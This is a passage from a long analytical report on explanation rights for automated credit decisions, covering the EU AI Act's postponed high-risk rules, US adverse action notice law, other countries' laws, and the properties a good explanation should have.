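The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The new Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, except for one provision on guidelines. Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, Section 2 includes Articles 11, 13 and 14, and Section 3 includes Article 26. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as a bank's credit classifier, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products such as medical devices.

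The right to an explanation is in Article 86, part of Chapter IX on supervision and remedies. The amending regulation neither changes the article nor gives it a new date, and the Act's general date is still 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the right therefore already applies. The Future of Life Institute's page on the article also gives 2 August 2026.

The drafting supports this reading. The legislators kept a single paragraph of Article 6 out of the postponement and gave Articles 102 to 110 their own date, so they could easily have postponed Article 86 too. Their reasons for the delay also fit Article 86 poorly. Recital 40 of the European Union's amending regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities, but a bank does not need a technical standard to tell A what its software did. The recital also refers only to the obligations in the three postponed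 sections.

Article 86 may have no effect on Annex III systems before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply until then. Another reading is that Article 86 applies sooner, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list that is already published. That reading works for credit scoring, but less well for systems that might qualify for Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. That exemption is also postponed, so there is no settled way yet to decide who can use it. Under the same reading, a bank that bought its classifier would have to explain decisions for more than a year before the provider had to supply the information that Article 13 requires.

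Published commentary gives some support to both sides. SZA, a German law firm, describes the rules on high-risk systems as postponed for companies that provide or deploy them, which would include Article 86 if taken at face value. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), from another German firm, stresses that the general date stands and that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system, which favours checking each article separately. None of these sources settles whether Article 86 is postponed, because general statements about "the high-risk rules" do not establish whether the delay covers a right outside the postponed chapter.

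On Article 113 alone, the case for August 2026 looks somewhat stronger. But another provision may make the answer almost irrelevant.

### Systems already in use

Article 111(2) covers systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. The Act's bans on certain AI practices apply regardless, but the article makes no such exception for Article 86.

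Every credit classifier in use today was in service before 2 December 2027. If Article 111(2) is read literally, no bank using one currently owes anyone an Article 86 explanation, even if Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The right would not apply to any system until December 2027.

The protection could also last much longer than that. If the bank started using its classifier in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, an applicant refused in 2030 would still have no Article 86 right. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, later units of the same type and model share the protection as long as the design stays the same. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the date of the first unit is decisive. A second bank could therefore buy the same classifier in 2029 and benefit too.

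Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A benefits office would therefore eventually have to explain decisions made with an old system, while a private bank might not.

Article 111(2) can arguably be read more narrowly. Recital 39 is mostly about providers, certification and the sale of further units, which suggests that the legislators wanted to spare companies from redesigning finished products. Explaining a decision does not require a redesign. The Court of Justice relied heavily on purpose when it interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation, and it could do so again. However, the legislators also promised in the same recital that protected systems can stay on the market without "any additional obligations", and they explicitly kept the bans in force for old systems but did not do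 the same for Article 86. The literal reading is therefore probably the safer prediction.

Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Banks regularly refit credit models to newer data, which changes the weights but may leave the features and method unchanged. Most classifiers would lose their exemption within a few years if each refit counted, but some could keep it indefinitely if refits didn't count. For now, someone in A's position would do better to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and add Article 86 to the letter in case it applies.

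### Standards and guidelines

The Act never defines "interpret". The EU normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, translate legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Providers can comply in other ways, but then have to show that their method is good enough.

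In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality. The others, including those on transparency and human oversight, were still in development.

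The size of the project is part of the explanation. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes a committee with hundreds of experts from 35 countries and a conflict between working quickly and reaching broad agreement. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the package allows a draft that wins its public enquiry vote to skip the usual formal vote, and calls for small groups of already active experts to finish the texts.

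The documents most relevant to explanations have also been reorganised several times. An early plan, recorded by the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), combined logging, transparency and human oversight in one part of a standard. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still listed transparency and human oversight together, but the two are now separate. The human oversight draft came out in August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN sells copies of the draft from 105.20 euros.

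The transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, should help providers decide what makes an output interpretable. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a source of terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. Because the standard has to suit credit scoring, exam marking and border control, it is unlikely to specify whether a bank should use SHAP, responsibility or counterfactuals. It is also aimed mainly at organisations that supply AI systems. The presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard does not extend to Article 86, so a bank could buy a classifier that fully meets the standard and still send A a useless letter.

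These texts may in practice decide what a vague legal word means, so it matters who can follow their drafting. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission oversees the process. In a letter to the Commission's president, her office welcomed the Commission's cooperation but found that important issues remained, particularly about transparency.

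The Commission has also published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk (Kowalski, 2026), which should help with borderline cases under Annex III. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act transparency guidelines issued* explains that the Commission's separate draft on transparency concerns Article 50, under which companies must, for example, tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. This draft does not cover what makes a high-risk system's output interpretable, though its title could suggest that it does.

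The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which contain every duty in the table above except the one in Article 86. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could still explain what Article 86 means by "the main elements of the decision" without waiting for a court ruling.

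## Reason notices and explanation rights outside the EU

Lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants reasons since 1977, four decades before the GDPR applied. Two federal laws govern the letter they send, called an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to the lender's reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit agencies, entitles them to information about any credit score the lender used. Both laws apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so a US bank can't avoid them by having a loan officer review each refusal.

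### What the notice has to contain

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If it refuses, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, reproduces a passage of the regulation under which it is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark or did not meet the lender's internal standards. A US bank therefore could not send Applicant A a letter stating only that the score was below a threshold, though a narrow reading of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would allow it.

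The official commentary to the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful".

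The commentary sets a much lower standard for detail. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A complete and accurate notice can therefore leave out what the applicant would have to change, and by how much.

Applicant A would probably get a notice listing income, payment history and the missing guarantor. The notice must list income because the commentary requires lenders to disclose any factor that leads to automatic denial. It should also list the other two factors because together they were also enough for a refusal. This is better than a notice that lists only income, but A still could not tell which changes would have been enough for approval.

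Many lenders combine a scoring system with human judgement. The commentary requires the reasons to come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender must therefore give reasons even after a genuine human review, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR such a review can remove the duty.

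#### The credit score's own reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a report from a credit agency. Since July 2011, the refusal notice has also had to include any credit score the lender used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. Federal Reserve Board (2011) added this information to the model notices in Regulation B so that one letter could satisfy both the Act and Regulation B.

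The lender must give its own reasons as well as the key factors in the credit score, because a score and a decision can have different explanations. Suppose a large card balance slightly lowers an applicant's score, but the bank refuses the loan because the applicant earns too little. The card balance is a key factor in the score, but income is the reason for the refusal, and the applicant needs both to understand what happened. The US rules require the lender to include both in its letter, whereas the SCHUFA ruling made the credit agency answerable too.

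The applicant's rights still depend partly on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after looking at their rental history. If the history came from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies. If the borrower supplied their own bank statements, the Act's rules on agency reports do not apply, but the lender must still give its reasons under Regulation B.

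### The official ways of choosing reasons

A traditional credit scoring system, or scorecard, awards points for each factor and adds them up. Everyone who reaches the pass mark gets the loan. When someone falls short, it isn't obvious which factor caused the denial, because more points on any of them would have helped.

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose which reasons to give. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or furthest below the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results "substantially similar to either of these methods".

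Here is an example with three factors and a pass mark of 100. The applicant has 80 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Near-pass average | Points short | All-applicant average | Points short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Income | 35 | 37 | 2 | 70 | 35 |
| Job tenure | 25 | 20 | none (5 ahead) | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 22 | 140 | 60 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls furthest short on payment history, by 25 points. Income hardly matters in this comparison, because people near the pass mark also have modest incomes. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls furthest short on income, by 35 points. A lender may use either comparison, so the main reason it gives can differ even when the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same.

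Each of these shortfalls is an explanation score, and the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of comparison group. Lenders who use SHAP also have to choose a comparison group.

The near-pass comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to reapply, because it shows how they differ from the people they need to resemble, but it doesn't settle what they should do. This applicant needs 20 more points, and could get them by raising their score for either payment history to 40 or income to 55, if the scorecard allows it. Improving a payment history can take years, so a better-paid job may be easier to get. In that case, the all-applicant comparison would have pointed to the more practical remedy, but only by luck, since neither method accounts for what people can change.

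The difference matters less if the lender prints several reasons. With the all-applicant comparison, a careful lender would list both income and payment history. With the near-pass comparison, it might reasonably leave income out, because a two-point gap hardly looks like a principal reason. The problem grows with the number of factors. A lender that uses three factors can list them all, but one that uses 200 will probably print four, and the two comparisons could produce lists with nothing in common. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which method it used.

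The averages can also change, because the commentary allows lenders to calculate them either while developing the system or while using it. If a lender updates them regularly, two identical applicants who apply a year apart could get different main reasons from the same scorecard because the other applicants have changed.

Under both methods, Applicant A falls furthest short on income. The bank's three-feature rule works like a scorecard with 2 points for a sufficient income, 1 for a clean payment history, 1 for a guarantor and a pass mark of 3. A has no points. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, people who score exactly 3 all have 2 points for income and average half a point on each of the other factors. A is therefore 2 points behind them on income and half a point behind on each of the others. The average for all applicants is 1 point for income and half a point for each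 of the others, which puts A 1 point behind on income and half a point behind on the rest.

Many machine learning classifiers cannot be rewritten as a scorecard like this, because the effect of income may depend on dozens of other features. There are then no fixed points for income and no average to compare them with. Lenders that use these classifiers need another method, and explanation scores such as SHAP are an obvious candidate. The commentary's general allowance for "various methods" probably covers them. But lenders will find it hard to show that a new method gives results substantially similar to those of the official methods when the official methods do not work on their classifier.

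### Complex algorithms after the 2025 withdrawals

The CFPB addressed this problem in Circular 2022-03. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the circular bars lenders from using a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB also warned that methods for explaining a classifier after the fact only approximate it. It said lenders must therefore be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

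Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist in the CFPB's sample notice, which includes reasons such as an insufficient number of credit references. The CFPB said a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the list if it doesn't specifically and accurately describe the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

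Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice gives general reasons: the agency wanted to issue guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The notice does not criticize either circular's reasoning, and it describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

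The withdrawal left the underlying duty in place. It did not change the statutes, Regulation B or the official commentary, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in an article for lawyers (NCLC, 2025). The agency cannot easily withdraw the regulation or commentary because it made them through a formal process with public consultation. The group's lawyers represent consumers and have an interest in this reading, but the text supports it. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors actually scored, so lenders must be able to identify those factors to comply.

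Some detail has been lost, though. The commentary doesn't warn about approximate explanations, and it lets lenders write only "length of residence", which fits poorly with the 2023 circular's requirement to say more than "purchasing history". A lender that sends vague reasons now has a better defence than in 2024. It also has less reason to expect a federal investigation, because the agency has dismissed most of its enforcement actions, according to *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Other federal regulators and applicants can still bring cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

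*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a newer Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, under which lenders that use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawn 2022 circular required almost exactly this, so the new one would be surprising from an agency that had just decided to avoid such guidance. Without an official text or a second report, lenders should not assume that the new circular exists.

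#### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The agency did change Regulation B itself, in a rule of 22 April 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims of discrimination based on unequal results, and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. It took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. Several organisations have sued to overturn it, as National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out. The changes the agency lists in its overview, CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, do not include any to adverse action notices.

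Under a second rule, of 1 May, lenders will no longer have to include their reasons for refusing small business loans in the data they report. Applicants keep their right to a notice, but people outside the bank will find it harder to compare the reasons that thousands of businesses received.

### Newer laws in US states and other countries

Like the GDPR, the newer laws mostly apply when automation is used, and they cover more than credit. The table compares them with the two US credit laws.

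| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person is entitled to | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit, or a change to worse terms | Specific principal reasons | 1977 |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | An adverse decision based wholly or partly on a credit agency's report | Notice that the lender used the report, and any credit score with its key factors | 1971; score and factors since 2011 |
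| California's rules on automated decision technology | A significant decision in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement | On request, the logic, the outcome and how the business used the output | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology |
| Colorado's amended AI law | For banks, use of AI in decisions that affect customers | Disclosure of AI use and, after a refusal, the data it used and a way to correct them | 1 January 2027 |
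| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, about the logic involved | 5 February 2026 in its present form |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use of high-impact AI, which can include loan screening | The main criteria behind the result, as far as technically feasible | 22 January 2026 |
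| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | An explanation, on request | 1 November 2021 |
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | On request, clear information about the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | September 2020 |

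#### Decisions with a human involved

California, the UK and Brazil all exclude decisions in which a person plays a real part. Under California's quite strict definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European authorities' test under the GDPR and has the same drawback. Applicants are not covered if their bank's loan officers review the output carefully.

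Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law separates two rights that the GDPR puts close together. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and they can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Only the right to refuse includes the word "solely", so the right to an explanation may well be wider. But the article doesn't specify what the explanation must cover, which gives the company a lot of freedom in writing it.

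#### What the explanation has to cover

California's rules come closest to the European Court's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case. They require information about the logic that lets a person understand how the technology processed their own data to produce an output about them, so a general description of the system would not be enough. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Applicant A would probably gain little from them, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a bank holds on a loan applicant. The rules matter more to a rejected job applicant, who has no general right to a notice of reasons like the one lenders send.

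Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, then postponed and amended it before it took effect. The original version would have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI system contributed. Under the amended law, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks must from January 2027 clearly disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes.

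A full list of the data used helps people find errors. If Applicant A's file shows a missed payment that A actually made, A can see the mistake and have it corrected, whereas a US federal notice might give only "payment history" as a reason. But A cannot tell from a list of 200 items which of them led to the refusal. Federal law still requires the principal reasons, so a refused borrower in Colorado should get both the list and the reasons. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). People who already have a loan may benefit too.

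The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its 2025 act replaced Article 22's near-ban on solely automated decisions. Companies may now make these decisions on any lawful basis the act allows, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must give people information about the decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. UK law also keeps the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit. Whether those words require an explanation of an individual decision therefore remains open in the UK.

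#### Systems that are hard to explain, or secret

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides that affected people should be able to get a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, much like Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies that supply or use high-impact AI to plan how they will explain results and the main criteria behind them, and how they will outline the training data. These duties apply only as far as is technically feasible. A bank with a very opaque classifier could argue that little explanation is feasible, and so owe less than a bank with a simpler one. The European Court in Dun & Bradstreet and the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular took the opposite position, making companies responsible for the difficulty of explaining their systems.

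Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people a separate right to ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision. They can also refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Applicant A could use these rights if no loan officer took part in the decision.

Brazil's Article 20 names credit profiles, so it clearly covers an automatic loan refusal. It lets a company withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination. An audit could reveal much that a letter to the applicant would not, because the authority can examine many decisions at once. However, the authority does not have to conduct one, and the applicant may still get no answer if it does. The law originally entitled people to have a human review the decision, but a 2019 amendment removed the requirement that the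 reviewer be human, so a bank may be able to answer a request for review by running another program.

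## What makes an explanation good

How good an explanation is depends on what its reader wants to do with it, so an explanation that suits one reader can be useless to another. Applicant A, who has an insufficient income, no clean payment history and no guarantor, may want to understand the bank's refusal, contest it, or get a loan next time. A loan officer who oversees the classifier needs to judge whether its output makes sense in this case. An auditor needs to find out whether the classifier treats thousands of applicants properly.

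### What the explanation is for

Most research on helping applicants who have been refused concerns recourse, which means advice on what to change to get a better decision in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability, which it defines as giving a person enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked. It also distinguishes both from justifying the use of the classifier as a whole. For that justification, the bank and its experts have to show that the classifier is reliable, whereas an applicant who contests a refusal has to find the mistake alone.

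A letter that explains recourse well may still give a person little help in contesting the decision. Suppose A's file wrongly shows a missed payment, and the bank writes "with a sufficient income and a guarantor, you would have got the loan". The letter is accurate, but it doesn't mention payment history, so A doesn't learn about the error. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. A plain list of the data used, like the one Colorado's law requires, would make this error easier to find.

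*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines more exactly what a wrong decision is. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and approves those above a threshold. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the applicant's true features support a probability above the threshold even though the bank's estimate fell below it.

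According to Freiesleben and colleagues, common explanation methods do not establish either kind of error. Their example uses LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a classifier's behaviour around one case. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a refused applicant's chance of approval. This is probably a mistake, but it only shows that the classifier goes wrong somewhere near this applicant, and the refusal itself may still be right.

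They propose three other kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- equally good models disagree about the applicant
- the bank used wrong data, and correcting them changes the decision
- the bank overlooked a fact that overrules the prediction

Correcting the payment history would not be enough for A, because the classifier would still reject the application because of A's income. A newly signed employment contract might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people already have some rights to such evidence under EU law. The clearest case is wrong data, which the GDPR lets people correct. It is harder to see how A would discover that an equally good model would have approved the loan, since A has neither the bank's data nor a second model.

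Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the classifier. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment left open how the bank should choose the variations it reports, and this would ease that problem. A could ask about a guarantor alone, then about a guarantor and a higher income, and have a usable answer after two questions.

A good explanation requires records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the organisation never recorded.

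### Causes, contrasts and questions

Philosophers disagree about what explanations are, and explanation researchers have borrowed from several of them. On James Woodward's account, a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. X causes Y if an intervention that changes X, and doesn't affect Y in any other way, changes Y. This account suits classifiers well because a bank, for example, can change one input value and run its classifier again.

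Changing any one of A's three values on its own would not reverse the refusal, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them contributed. The usual remedy is to change something else first. If A had a guarantor, changing A's income would reverse the refusal, so income counts as a cause. The responsibility score builds on this idea.

Peter Lipton stressed that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good answer cites a difference between the two. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) add that people often don't state the alternative, and that the explanation leaves out facts common to both cases.

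Suppose A's neighbour also has a poor payment history but got a loan, thanks to a sufficient income and a guarantor. Income and the guarantor explain why their outcomes differ. Payment history doesn't, although it counted against A. If A asks instead about a colleague who got a loan with a sufficient income, a clean history and no guarantor, the answer is income and payment history. The two official American ways of choosing reasons differ in the same way, because they use different comparison groups. A might also be asking why the program refused the loan rather than passing the case to a loan officer, which no explanation score for A's features can answer.

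Tim Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences introduced many AI researchers to this work. It also emphasised that people select a few causes out of many when they explain something. The official commentary to the US lending rules similarly discourages long lists of reasons. The drawback is that whoever writes the letter chooses which reasons to include.

An explanation can usefully include a change that would not have helped. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gives the example of Cora, a 57-year-old whose bank rejected her application for $14,318. One version of the feedback tells her that the bank would have rejected her even if she had asked for only $1,397. The other adds "because your Age is 57". A similar letter could tell A that a guarantor alone would have changed nothing because of the low income, saving A a wasted search. Cora also learns from the added words that her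 age mattered, and can ask whether the lender was allowed to use it.

Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a question, which covers all of these. They add that a legal explanation does not have to fit one person's way of thinking, because the law allows it to be written for an "average" customer. That is practical for a bank with a million customers, but the bank still has to guess which question A had in mind.

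### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A person can understand exactly how a decision came about and still have no reason to accept it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, illustrate this with a credit model that estimates the risk of default. The model starts from an average risk of 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8. The bank refuses because 0.8 is above its limit. These numbers fully account for the result, but they don't justify the decision. A justification would explain why the limit is where it is and why the bank may hold past defaults against an applicant.

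Tajouri and colleagues note that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation" or explicitly requires a justification. An explicit requirement may not be needed, though, since *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports broad agreement that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues for justification in credit law. Explanation methods grew out of developers' need to find faults and improve models. Consumers need something they can act on, which a list of weights doesn't give them. Górski compares the bank to a judge. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired during deliberation. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided,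 and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should meet the same standard.

The Consumer Credit Directive gives this argument some support, because it requires an explanation of more than the logic of the processing. It also requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances, so a bank could justify a refusal against that legal standard. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need to know the rationale for a decision, as well as how the system works, in order to contest it.

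The problem is that someone can write a justification without describing the system at all. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) regard this as an advantage in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that an explanation must give the reasons that actually produced a decision, while a justification need only give good reasons for it. Doctors justifiably prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, and people could likewise trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain.

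That may be a sensible way to decide whether to use a model, but it is much less reassuring to someone affected by its decisions. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs that cuts a patient's chance by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm can reduce trust in it. But a patient would discover the sports car rule only from an explanation of how the algorithm works, because a justification could list the legitimate medical factors and leave the car out.

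The same could happen to A. If the bank's classifier had refused A because of a postcode, the bank could still write a plausible letter about A's low income. Górski concedes that a language model could produce "seemingly convincing" justifications from the details of a case, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Such rules would help only if they matched what the classifier does, so the bank would still need an accurate explanation of the classifier.

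The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports this view, because it entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A justification should start with an accurate account of what the classifier did, and then explain why the bank is allowed to decide that way. Górski is therefore right that a bank should not stop at a list of numbers. If the bank can't explain why its decision is allowed, the applicant has good reason to contest the refusal.

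### From legal duties to technical properties

Engineers can't build "meaningful" or "clear" into a system without deciding what those words require. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that laws such as the GDPR contain no guidelines for turning their provisions into system requirements. Researchers have tried to supply such guidelines by linking the legal duties to properties of explanation methods, most commonly faithfulness, stability, resistance to manipulation and brevity.

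Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) describes a usual test, which is to predict the classifier's decisions from the explanation and count how often the predictions are right. Suppose A's bank explained its classifier by the simpler rule "we approve everyone with a sufficient income". That rule correctly predicts the decision for seven of the eight possible applicants, including A, a score of 87.5%. Yet it would lead A to think that a better job was enough, when the bank would still reject A after that change, which is the one case the rule gets wrong.

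Stability means that an explanation changes little between repeated runs or nearly identical cases. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. This seems too strong as a general rule. A program that searches for counterfactuals might tell A to get a better income and a guarantor on one run, and a better income and a clean history on the next. Both answers are true, but two identical applicants could get different letters, and a court might reasonably ask why.

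Resistance to manipulation usually means that small, deliberate changes to the input cannot distort the explanation. But an applicant refused a loan has more to fear from manipulation by the bank that provides the explanation. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe "fair-washing", in which a company presents an explanation that looks fairer than the model behind it. A method that withstands tampering by outsiders can still let the bank choose whichever of several explanations makes it look best.

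Brevity makes an explanation easier to read but conflicts with completeness. *From Abstract Desiderata to Concrete Tasks* (2026) criticizes surveys for listing desirable properties without working out how those properties depend on each other or when a method can satisfy them together.

#### Two ways of mapping law to properties

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues propose five technical and five legal requirements. The technical ones include faithfulness, robustness and homogeneity, which means that explanations are equally faithful for different groups, such as men and women. Legally, an explanation should fit the applicable law, serve that law's purpose, and be truthful, intelligible and easy to obtain. A developer first uses the law and its purpose to choose a method, then checks the explanation against the technical and remaining legal requirements, and finally checks whether the result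 serves the law's purpose, starting again if it doesn't. They consider the technical requirements measurable, but say the legal ones "do not permit a quantitative analysis".

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examine 17 properties of explanations across different fields of law and show that the properties needed depend heavily on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for defects can use a method that gives different explanations each time, because repeated runs may reveal more faults. A refused applicant needs consistent explanations, since a layperson cannot tell which of two explanations is right. The applicant also needs a procedure for objecting and an explanation that can be saved for later, neither of which depends on the mathematics of the method.

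For refused applicants, Fresz and colleagues recommend counterfactuals together with feature scores, because a counterfactual alone reveals little about how the decision was made. They wrote before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which did not require scores. Scores would add little to a good counterfactual for A if there were only three features, but with 200 they could identify influential features that the counterfactual did not mention.

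Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully meet the legal requirements, especially on faithfulness and on estimating how far to trust an explanation. They suggest comparing several methods as a partial substitute for proof of faithfulness. But methods can agree and still be wrong, and there is no established way to settle a disagreement. Comparing methods on A would raise this second problem, since responsibility and SHAP disagree about A's three features.

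### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues calculated how well ten explanation methods suit particular articles of the AI Act. One of the three authors, a legal expert, grouped the Act's explanation duties, and the team translated them into properties.

| Property | Article 86 (affected person) | Articles 13–14 (deployer and overseer) | Article 11 and Annex IV (documentation) |
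|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that mattered | Mandatory | Preferable | Mandatory |
| Leaves out no feature that mattered | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | To a reasonable extent | Mandatory |
| Stable | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Brief | Mandatory | Not required | Not required |
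| Detailed | Not required | Not required | Mandatory |

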